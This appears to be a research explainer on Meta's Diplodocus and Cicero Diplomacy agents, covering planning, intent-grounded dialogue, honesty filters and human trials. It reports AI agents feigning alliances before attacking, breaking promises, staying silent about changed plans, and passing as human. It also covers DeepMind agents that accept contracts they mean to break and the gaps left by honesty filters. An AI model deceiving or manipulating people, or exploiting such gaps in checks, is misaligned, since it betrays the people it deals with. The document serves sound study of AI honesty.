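In chess and Go, imitation combined with this kind of search predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone. For the strongest Maia network, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the improvement was larger for stronger players, as one would expect if strong players plan more. Jacob and colleagues found no clear improvement in Diplomacy, where piKL only matched the imitation network's accuracy. DipLLM, a general language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy, later used a similar objective.

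### Diplodocus

Using a single *λ* assumes that all players are equally attached to human habits, but some calculate more than others. Diplodocus therefore draws a *λ* for every player in each round of planning from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. In the example above, if half of all players have a *λ* of 0.1 and the rest have 0.0001, the combined prediction is about 15% for A, 14% for B and 71% for C. This gives the strong action most of the probability but still allows for players who follow habit.

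When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, it uses the lowest anchor strength, 0.0001. At that setting, an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000, so human habits have little effect on its choice. The anchor mainly helps it predict the other players. Diplodocus uses a higher value, 0.01, only on the opening turn, to make its openings more varied and humanlike.

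Diplodocus also uses piKL during training. Its networks start from human games and improve through self-play, but in every practice game the planner keeps all seven players near the same fixed anchor. The networks therefore learn how good a position is when strong but recognizably human players continue from it. This prevented the drift that made DORA and the human-start agent worse at predicting people as they trained, and Diplodocus remained accurate as it became stronger.

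Meta's researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with *λ* values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. They tested both in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans. The players knew that an agent was playing but not which power it controlled. This secrecy mattered because, as Brown and colleagues report, some players in Meta's earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the agent to attack it.

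DORA and BRBot also took part. BRBot was trained to exploit the imitation network, as if every opponent were an exact copy of that network, including its blunders. Each of the four agents played 50 games. The ranks below are among the 43 participants with at least five games and are based on Elo ratings that account for the opponents' strength and the country played.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
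|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus clearly outperformed the average player, but the lead over the best humans is well within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. Two people had higher averages, but one had played two games and the other only one. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

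The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was also too small to be conclusive in this tournament. It was larger against a pool of other programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. This supports the idea that a planner should predict that people will make sensible corrections to their habits. A planner that relies on opponents making the imitation network's blunders will choose risky moves that fail when real opponents don't make them.

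Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. Each expert saw a different set of seven games per agent, which may explain part of the disagreement.

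### Moves that people would avoid

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, includes several examples of unconventional play by agents trained to stay near human play. They come from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and played against Diplodocus.

Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus often built mainly fleets early in the game and used them to take Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so its western border was exposed to France. According to Zijlstra, most French players didn't attack because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. The opening therefore depended on how people would react, and it usually worked.

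In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers early on, which players in games without messages normally take as a declaration of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they stood, although they needed no support. Zijlstra read this as an offer of alliance and started to cooperate. When he left his position slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus chooses its orders afresh each turn, so what looks like a planned deception may have been a series of orders that each rated highest at the time.

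Zijlstra also describes a game in which Diplodocus, as England, abandoned its entire homeland to take territory that was easier to defend, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured its home centers and finished in a very strong position. One of the three expert reviewers saw Diplodocus-Low do something similar, with English units in Portugal while a German unit held Edinburgh. Unlike Zijlstra, that reviewer thought such adventures sometimes worked but generally failed. The tournament scores are better evidence than memorable games of whether a style is good on average.

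These moves fit the way Diplodocus plans. It uses human habits to predict its opponents but almost ignores those habits when choosing its own orders. Dharna and colleagues add that such agents learn to maximize their average score, whereas people often try to avoid the worst outcomes. Zijlstra's experience supports this. Under attack, he now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia sooner than he used to and worries less about his home centers. He still avoids the full naval opening as Germany because he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he could otherwise do well in, although he suspects it would raise his average.

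### How Cicero adds conversation to the plan

Messages change what players are likely to do, so Cicero needs an anchor policy that takes them into account. Cicero's builders fine-tuned a language model to predict all seven players' orders from the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations. The model's input is limited to information available to Cicero, so if Cicero plays Italy, it includes Italy's messages with Austria but not Austria's messages with Russia.

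Using this model's predictions directly would be risky. Bakhtin and colleagues found that such models learn misleading connections between words and actions. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so an agent that imitated these games became friendlier toward anyone who sent it a lot of messages, whatever they said. Cicero's planner therefore corrects the predictions with piKL. It accounts for whether people usually do what the conversation suggests and whether the speaker would gain by doing something else, but it has no lie detector for incoming messages.

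In one of the researchers' test positions, Cicero plays France, which is fighting England and has just proposed a truce. If England agrees and offers to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will leave. Cicero then pulls back its own fleet as agreed and moves armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack with about 90% confidence and attacks first. In a third version, England agrees but also asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero's planner calculates that this would leave France too exposed, so Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

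Planning is more complicated than in the no-press game because conversations are private. If Cicero and Austria secretly agree on a move to Venice, France cannot react to the agreement, but a planner that adjusted all seven predictions together would wrongly let France react. Cicero therefore considers one opponent at a time. It selects 35 plausible actions for each player, then runs 256 rounds of piKL for itself and the chosen opponent. It uses a faster network, which ignores messages, for the other five players. It repeats this for each of the six opponents, again with a range of *λ* values.

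Cicero predicts the orders of the six other players separately, so its predictions may not fit together. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support a French move to either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero does not know which. If the planner treats each country's choice as an independent 50–50 guess, Germany will support the wrong move in half of the combinations. To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as its training has led it to expect. In the example, the matching combinations would count double and the others would count for nothing.

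Cicero then chooses the single action that maximizes *u*(*a*) + *λ* ln *τ*(*a*), with *λ* = 0.003. In the earlier example, the penalty for choosing C instead of the far more common A would be only 0.003 × ln(0.70 / 0.05), or about 0.008, which C's higher value easily outweighs. But if two actions are almost equally good, Cicero chooses the one that fits better with its conversations. It repeats the whole calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and the planned orders guide what it writes next.

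Cicero learned to estimate how good a position is through self-play without messages, because simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. In place of these conversations, its builders used an anchor policy that covers all seven players' orders together. In the human records, allies' orders tend to match because the players have talked, and a network trained on these records can learn that pattern without seeing any messages.

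To measure what planning and self-play added, the researchers had one agent play against six copies of another, in 280 games per pairing. Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated human messages and orders, and one imitation agent scored 4.5% against six Ciceros. When Cicero used position estimates learned only from human games, without self-play, its score against the imitation agents fell to 25.8%. These results overstate how well Cicero would do against people, because frequent messages easily swayed the imitation agents. Sending more messages to Cicero had almost no effect, which suggests that the planner corrected this mistake.

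Cicero's planner uses conversation only as evidence about the current turn. It does not model how a message or a broken agreement might affect an alliance several game years later. An expert who reviewed Diplodocus-Low noticed a similar weakness in the no-press game. The agent made good efforts to build alliances but seemed to reevaluate them every turn, sometimes before they had brought any benefit.

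## How Cicero tied its messages to its planned moves

Cicero's planner guides its dialogue model through an intent, a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The dialogue model receives the intent, the board and the conversation so far, and writes a message that fits them. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a request for that support.

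Bakhtin and colleagues adopted this design mainly to make Cicero play better. A model that only imitates human messages has no plan, and it often suggests illegal or pointless moves. The design also made Cicero fairly honest, because its messages describe the orders it currently plans to give. Its degree of honesty depends on how the researchers trained the dialogue model and which orders the intent includes.

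### Labeling human messages with orders

To train the dialogue model, the researchers needed millions of human messages, each paired with the intent behind it. The webDiplomacy records contain the messages and the final orders, but not what a player was planning when writing each message.

The final orders would make poor labels because players often change their plans after later messages, and some lie. Suppose a player writes "I'll leave Belgium alone" and then attacks Belgium. If the final orders were the label, the dialogue model would learn to deny planned attacks, and it would write lies when given a true plan.

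The researchers instead labeled each message with the orders it implied, whatever the player did later. To produce these labels, they trained another network, the intent model, to predict orders from conversations. It had to learn from turns on which players meant what they said, but nobody had marked the lies in the records. They therefore used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns most likely to be followed by one.

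To label a message, the researchers gave the intent model the conversation only up to that message, followed by two invented messages in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders". This led the model to predict orders as if the two players had just reached an agreement.

In one of the paper's examples, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France answers that its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. England's opening question is labeled as support for a French unit that stays in Belgium, because England was asking about that. Only England's later message is labeled as support for the move to Holland.

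Bakhtin and colleagues tested the method on 194 messages they had labeled by hand. A basic version of the intent model predicted the right orders for 77% of them. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies raised it to 97%. The test covered only messages that refer to particular orders. Many Diplomacy messages are vaguer, and it is unclear what a correct label for them would be.

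### Where the intent comes from during play

During a game, the planner takes over the job of supplying intents. An intent has three parts, and only one of them is Cicero's own plan:

| Part of the intent | How Cicero chooses it | Relation to what Cicero will do |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's orders this turn | The planner's single best action | The same as the current plan |
| The recipient's orders this turn | The plausible action that is best for Cicero | A proposal or a guess |
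| Both players' later orders, through the next turn with movement | A network that imitates what people discuss | No planning behind them |

The match in the first row is exact. The planner selects a single set of orders for Cicero because, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain, a range of possible actions could make its messages inconsistent with its moves. The design gives Cicero no way to invent a different plan to show a particular player.

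The recipient's orders have to meet a much looser standard. An action qualifies if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, both in the planner's prediction and in the network that imitates human discussion. Cicero then picks the qualifying action that gives it the highest expected score. Suppose the planner gives France a 60% chance of holding, a 30% chance of attacking Italy and a 10% chance of supporting Cicero. If all three actions also qualify under the imitation network, and the support would help Cicero most, the intent will include the support. The message will then probably ask for it, although the planner predicts that France will probably do something else.

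### One message from plan to text

In another example from the paper, England, presumably Cicero, suggests to France that they both move to the English Channel so that their fleets block each other from entering. France declines because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to guard against Italy.

This reply makes the planner run again. It now predicts that the French fleet in Brest will move to the Mid-Atlantic, and it chooses orders for England that include a move from London to the North Sea. Both moves go into the intent. The dialogue model then generates the message "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." The filters check the message, Cicero sends it, and the planner runs once more.

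Suppose Germany then writes to warn that France is heading for the Channel after all. The planner runs again, and the new plan moves the fleet in London to the Channel. If the turn ends now, Cicero submits this plan and the fleet enters the Channel. Cicero has broken its promise to France, but it did not lie, because it was planning to go to the North Sea when it made the promise.

Cicero might not tell France about the change. Any new message to France would be based on the new plan, but Cicero does not have to send one. The network that decides when to write, and to whom, takes the board and the conversations as input, but not the intents. The researchers added a rule that makes Cicero contact a player with whom it plans to cooperate, but not one that makes it contact a player after abandoning their agreement.

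Cicero is slightly inclined to keep its word because of the small penalty for actions that look unlikely given its conversations. If the promised action looks ten times as likely as the alternative, the difference in penalty is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7% of the points in a game. Even if it looks a hundred times as likely, the difference is only 1.4%, so a fairly small gain is enough to outweigh a promise.

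A truthful message can give Cicero a reason to abandon the plan it described. If Cicero, playing England, tells France that it is going to the North Sea, France may leave the Channel unguarded, which makes the Channel more attractive. When the planner runs again after the message, it can switch to that move. To France, this would look the same as a deliberate trap, but Cicero does not plan such traps, because it judges possible messages on the assumption that it will carry out its current plan.

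### How much the intents improved the messages

To see what the intents contributed, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. One saw only the conversation, another also saw the board and recent orders, and the full version saw the intent as well. Two expert players judged the messages that each version wrote in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| What the model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
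|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Giving the model the board state did the most to prevent mistakes about the board. Adding the intent mainly helped messages agree with the plan, cutting the number that conflicted with it from 21 to 9. Four more messages were also consistent with the board, but that difference could be chance.

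The version without intents already wrote messages consistent with the plan 83% of the time. This high rate is not very surprising, because a message can be consistent with a plan without revealing anything about it, and the board often suggests what a sensible player will do. The experts had also co-written the paper, though they did not know which version wrote each message. They chose the situations because they were interesting, so the error rates may not be typical of a whole game.

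Better messages did not lead to better results in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, the full version of Cicero scored 32.0%. It scored 35.5% without intents or filters, and 35.8% with intents but without the nonsense filters. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, so these differences may not be real. Frequent messages also swayed these agents easily, and Cicero sends more messages without filters. People are more likely to notice nonsense, but the researchers did not test Cicero against people with the intents switched off. The evidence therefore shows that intents made the messages more accurate, but not how much they affected Cicero's score.

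### What the filters caught

Even when given an intent, the dialogue model often made mistakes. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally. It therefore ran several checks on each candidate message before deciding whether to send it.

Cicero dropped a message if any of 16 classifiers flagged it as nonsense, meaning that it did not fit the board or the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the classifiers to distinguish human messages from damaged ones. They damaged messages by swapping place names, removing the preceding messages so that a reply no longer made sense, or blanking out half the words and having a weaker model fill the gaps. Some classifiers specialized in typical errors of language models, such as miscounting units or giving a bad reason after the word "because".

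In the games against people, these classifiers rejected 53% of the candidates. Many of the rejected messages were probably fine. In a set of messages from earlier games, experts had marked 24% as nonsense. The classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages, so about two-thirds of what they rejected was sensible. Losing sensible messages is reasonable if the model can quickly write replacements, although strict filters can also favor bland messages that say little. The researchers found only a small effect of this kind, with the median message becoming 7% shorter.

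Another filter rejected messages that would give a false impression of Cicero's plan. It used a network that predicts orders from conversations to compare the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the new message. For example, if Cicero planned to move to the North Sea but the message said it would enter the Channel, the probability of the planned move dropped and the filter rejected the message.

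Experts found 20 mismatches among 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero played against people. The filter caught 65% of them but also rejected 24% of the other messages. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of mismatches from about 2% to about 1%, although 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In the later games against people, the filter rejected 19% of the candidate messages.

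An expert player also reviewed the messages that this filter rejected in five games between copies of Cicero. Most were vague or poor but did not clearly contradict the plan. The expert found no rejected message that would have helped Cicero by misstating its plan.

The third check was meant to remove messages that would hurt Cicero's own position. Even an honest message can do this, as when a player tells a neighbor which of the neighbor's centers it is about to attack. Cicero sampled eight messages, predicted how the recipient would respond to each, and calculated how well its planned orders would do against that response. If the results for the best and worst messages differed by at least 0.7% of the points in a game or a tenth of the expected score, it discarded the worst three messages and chose at random among the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the check would apply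 about 15% of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

Simpler rules removed repeated messages, very short ones, insults, and references to things outside the game, such as time zones. In a sample of 1,330 raw messages, these rules rejected about 15%, mostly for being too short. Only four contained rude or offensive language.

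### What the honesty guarantee covers

Cicero's design guarantees only that, when it writes a message, the dialogue model receives the orders the planner has actually chosen for Cicero's own units on the current turn. This makes the message likely to reflect the plan at that moment, but the wording can still be wrong. In the experts' test, 7% of the unfiltered messages conflicted with the plan, and the mismatch filter missed about a third of such cases.

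Errors may be more common when Cicero plans to attack the recipient, which is when honesty matters most. People seldom announce an attack to the victim, so the training data contain few messages with a hostile intent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that such intents could take the dialogue model outside its training distribution.

The plan behind a message could also be slightly out of date. Turns in the games against people lasted five minutes, and writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds. To keep up, the researchers gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used a seventh to update the orders. The machine writing to France did not start over when Germany sent a message, so it could finish a message based on a plan that another machine had already replaced. Two players could briefly receive messages based on different plans, even though Cicero never planned to deceive either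 of them.

The guarantee says nothing about whether Cicero will carry out the plan. MetaAI_Official, the account that the Cicero team used to answer questions on Reddit, acknowledged that the agent did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but said that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Both statements fit the design. Several other things also fall outside the guarantee:

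- **Omissions.** Cicero can stay silent about an attack or talk about something else. The check for strategic harm encourages this, because it removes messages that give away too much. As *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out, Cicero can also just stop writing to a player.
- **Later turns.** If Cicero promises support for next year, the promise comes from the network that imitates what people tend to discuss, and no plan stands behind it.
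- **Other subjects.** An intent contains only orders for Cicero and the recipient. It does not cover what a third player said, why Cicero made a move, or whether it values an alliance. The nonsense classifiers may catch a false statement of this kind if it conflicts with the board or the conversation, but Cicero has no record of its reasons against which to check an explanation.
- **Influence.** Cicero selects the orders it proposes to the recipient, and some of its messages, for their effect on its own score. A proposal can be sincere about Cicero's moves and still be a poor deal for the other player.

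The researchers considered richer intents that could have specified a message's tone or the actions of third players, but decided against them because they are harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. A broader guarantee would have been similarly difficult, since software can compare a message with a list of orders much more easily than with a motive.

### Enforcing agreements instead

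Cicero ties its messages to its planned moves, but it can change those plans. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied ways to tie agreements to actions. Their Diplomacy agents exchange formal contracts about the next turn instead of using ordinary language. A contract either bans attacks between two players or specifies every order that both will give.

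In the simplest version, the software enforces the contracts, so agents cannot break them. It sets the probability of every action that would break the contract to zero and scales up the others. If an agent would choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the contract rules out A, the agent chooses B 60% of the time and C 40%.

To decide which contract to propose, the agents simulate the next turn with and without each one, and look for a deal where the product of the two players' gains is large. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises their chances to 16% and 11% has a product of 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13% has a product of 3 × 3 = 9. The agents prefer the second deal, which the other player is also more likely to accept. Agents that could make such detailed contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents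 that could not communicate. With contracts that only banned attacks, they won up to 56% more often.

The researchers then removed the enforcement and added agents that broke contracts. The more sophisticated kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and picks the best action in that case. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

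Like the Conditional Deviator, Cicero ends its planning by looking for the best response to what the other players will probably do. But when negotiating, the Conditional Deviator agrees to contracts without regard to whether it will keep them, whereas Cicero describes its current plan.

Kramár and colleagues tested two defenses. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others, the Sanctioning Agents, also punished the offender for the rest of the game. They chose actions that maximized their own chance of winning minus the offender's, so they would accept a lower chance of winning if it reduced the offender's chance by more. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, the Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

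Some incentive to break contracts remained despite the punishment. The researchers tuned an agent to break contracts only when it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. Against six Sanctioning Agents, it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than they did. In the games where it did break a contract, it typically waited until about four-fifths of the way through, and it won slightly more than half of them. Many human players follow a similar strategy. Punishing others also puts an agent at a disadvantage, so agents that continued to learn might gradually stop doing it.

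Ordinary Diplomacy has no enforced contracts, but players can and do punish those who break agreements. The DeepMind agents can tell exactly when someone has broken a contract, because a contract is a list of permitted actions. In a game played in ordinary language, however, an agent first has to work out what the other player promised.

### What a prompted model would need

In Duffy and colleagues' scaffold, a prompted model works in nearly the opposite order to Cicero, writing its messages first. After each round of negotiation, it summarizes the results and states its intent for the turn, including which agreed moves it plans to carry out. A separate prompt then requests its orders, and the model has to rely on its summary because this prompt doesn't include the full negotiations. The model may well have had a plan when it wrote the messages, but the scaffold has no orders from that point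 to compare them with.

A scaffold could reproduce Cicero's guarantee with a few changes. Before each message, it would ask the model for a complete set of orders and check them in the rules engine. It would then give these orders to the model as the basis for the message, and ask for new orders whenever a message arrived. At the deadline, it would submit the last recorded orders automatically, because if the model could choose new ones then, the recorded plan might not be the one it meant to follow.

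The scaffold would also need to check messages, because a general-purpose model can write a convincing denial even when its prompt contains a plan to attack. Cicero's dialogue model, by contrast, learned from examples in which the message matched the orders. A second model could predict the sender's orders from the conversation, without access to the plan. If a new message made the planned orders seem less likely, the scaffold would reject it, as Cicero's mismatch filter does. This would catch false statements about the planned moves but, like Cicero's filter, could miss omissions, false statements about later turns and false explanations.

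Checking the orders in the engine would also help detect promises that an agent lacks the ability to keep, which *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies. In Diplomacy, a model might sincerely promise support in a province that its unit cannot reach. A list of legal orders is enough to show that the unit cannot give that support.

A scaffold would have to go further than Cicero did to make a model keep its promises. Instructions alone are unlikely to be enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to break contracts when it was convenient. They did this less when told not to, but the instruction often substantially reduced what they gained from the contracts.

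Software can enforce an agreement if the players write it in a form the software can read. In the war game *Age of LLM*, a model can propose a ceasefire through a special field in its answer. If the opponent accepts, the engine blocks ordinary attacks by both sides for three turns. It does not enforce promises made only in messages. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares several forms of contract between language models, from plain language to more formal versions. A Diplomacy scaffold could similarly turn a promise into a list of permitted orders and remove all others from the model's options.

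However, this would bind only the model that uses the scaffold, and its opponents could still break their promises. The DeepMind agents that kept every contract were in the same position, and they won a third to half as often as the Conditional Deviators.

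## Cicero's results against people and what produced them

Meta's researchers tested Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. It played 40 full-press games, each against six people, and met 82 different opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The results showed that Cicero was a strong player, but not whether its success came from its planning or its conversation. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran another 24 games to find out, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was a fairly weak communicator.

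### Forty games in an anonymous league

Players in this "blitz" league had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game took less than two hours. Cicero scored 25.8% under sum-of-squares scoring, 1.8 times the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it scored more than double the human average, which is also true, but Cicero's high score lowered that average. If one player takes 25.8% of the points, the other six average (100 − 25.8) / 6, or 12.4%.

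Players could not see each other's usernames, and nobody told them that a program was in their games, although the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, said on the podcast No Priors that people behave very differently when they know they are talking to a bot. He had feared that players would notice within about five games and spend the rest of the trial hunting for it. Cicero got through all 40 games, although one player mentioned after a game that one of its accounts might be a bot. Cicero sent some odd messages, but Brown thinks people assumed the writer was distracted or drunk. After the trial, the researchers told all the players about Cicero and asked for consent to publish the conversations.

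### What the ranking means

Cicero's rank depends on how many games a participant must have played to be counted:

| Minimum number of games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10 |
| 2 | 46 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | 2 |

Six of the nine people who ranked above Cicero in the full list had played only one game, so a single good result was enough to put them there. The often-repeated claim that Cicero finished in the top 10% comes from the second row. In the third row, only one person ranked above Cicero, with an average of 35.1% over 11 games.

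These games are too few to tell whether that person was the better player. In the Diplodocus tournament, 50 games gave a margin of error of about four points. If scores varied as much in this league, the margin for 11 games would be eight or nine points, about the size of the gap. Cicero's margin would be between four and five points, so its lead over an even share is unlikely to be luck.

Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. Of the 21 participants, only six played at least five games. The organizers ranked participants by their best three results from up to six games, which favored those who played often.

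The 82 people Cicero played against were a mixed group, of whom 37 played only once and 14 scored nothing. The ranking also covers only games that Cicero took part in, so every player except Cicero had to face Cicero. The trial therefore shows that Cicero was well above the league's average and comparable to its best regular players, but not how it would do if all its opponents were experts.

The format may also have helped Cicero. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Cicero benefited from short turns, anonymity and one-off games in which nobody acquires a reputation. According to the critique, the key to online Diplomacy is a willingness to talk to others in detail. A person with five minutes has to choose whom to write to, while Cicero could hold six conversations at once. The critique's author did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship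 with full-length turns. Bakhtin and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

### Games against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues removed two of these advantages by telling players beforehand that they would face a computer and by giving them ten minutes per turn. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people played for more than 200 hours in total.

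Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. Still, chance alone would give them 20 or more wins only about one time in a hundred. The average number of centers at the end of the game is more informative, because it compares people and Cicero in the same country:

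| Country | Cicero | People | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better than people in all seven countries, although the difference was tiny for Italy, and people played England only five times. So it did not need secrecy or five-minute turns to beat people. However, it had a different advantage in these games, because most included several copies of Cicero that could work with one another, while in the league it could only find allies among people.

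Players also guessed which of their opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of Cicero opponents a player identified with the share of the player's guesses that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and even players facing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

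That conclusion may be too strong. The guesses improved during the game, but they are weak evidence that people could reliably tell Cicero from a human. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so if the F-score measures how well people found Cicero, a player who labeled every opponent as Cicero would have scored about 0.8. In a survey after the games, only 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs".

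### Lies, promises and persuasion

To study deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people mark every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers also compared messages with moves. They trained a program to translate messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, a structured notation for sentence meaning, and extracted the orders each message mentioned. If a player promised an order and did not give it, the program counted a broken promise.

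Measuring persuasion also requires knowing what a player would have done otherwise. People therefore entered their planned orders before negotiating, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, but England suggests Sweden. If Germany then moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it, but the move would not count as persuasion if Germany had already planned it.

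| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken promise | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero when the recipient was a person.

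The figures for broken promises are less reliable. The researchers checked a sample of about 4,800 messages and found that only 20 of the 39 flagged by the program contained real broken promises. The program had missed eight others. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another unit dislodged it, and the program misread this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also tended to misread short replies such as "Sure". If people wrote more of these than Cicero did, false alarms could explain much of the difference between them. The program also could not detect false offers of alliance that mentioned no particular moves, and people often lied in this way.

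People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the difference because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. People marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

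People also distrusted Cicero more, suspecting 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. But their suspicions were poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 messages from people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. People also later broke some promises that they had marked as true. France, for example, agreed in one such message to keep Burgundy clear but later moved there.

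### Does weak persuasion mean that dialogue didn't matter?

Wongkamjan and colleagues infer that Cicero won through strategy, since it beat people while persuading them less often than they persuaded each other. This fits how Meta's researchers designed it. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* quotes Brown as saying that Cicero did better the more strategy they could take away from the language model. *On the Diplomacy AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that Cicero was mediocre at tactics, poor at strategy and good at keeping up conversations. But that judgment is based on a single game on video, and the center counts from the 24 games make it hard to defend.

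Cicero's dialogue may have been useful despite its low persuasion rates, because the measure counts only changes to a player's planned orders. Cicero usually asks for something the recipient is reasonably likely to do anyway. A message that settles the details of a support order or keeps a neighbor from changing sides can be valuable without changing any planned orders. The messages Cicero receives also help its planner predict moves. The people in this study were suspicious of Cicero from the start, so it may have been more persuasive in the league.

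Cicero sent so many messages that even a low rate of successful persuasion could affect its games. Its copies sent 6,960 messages to people over the 24 games. If 8% of these were attempts at persuasion and 10.9% of the attempts worked, Cicero changed people's orders about 60 times, or two to three times per game, and a single changed order can decide who takes a center.

The league games offer more direct evidence that conversation helped Cicero to coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues recorded the orders that Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages, and compared them with its final orders. They counted coordinated supports, in which one player supports a move that the other actually makes, and effective supports, which change the outcome on the board. Both counts include support between Cicero and other players in either direction:

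| Orders | Coordinated supports per game | Effective supports per game |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero before the turn's messages | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Cicero's final orders | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Cicero's final orders fitted other players' moves better than its initial ones, but people still coordinated better with each other than with Cicero. Comparing the initial and final orders probably understates the effect of conversation, because the initial orders were compared with moves that other players made after talking to Cicero. Those players might have supported it less if it had stayed silent.

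### Cicero with fewer messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how Cicero's messages affect its results by restricting messages in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

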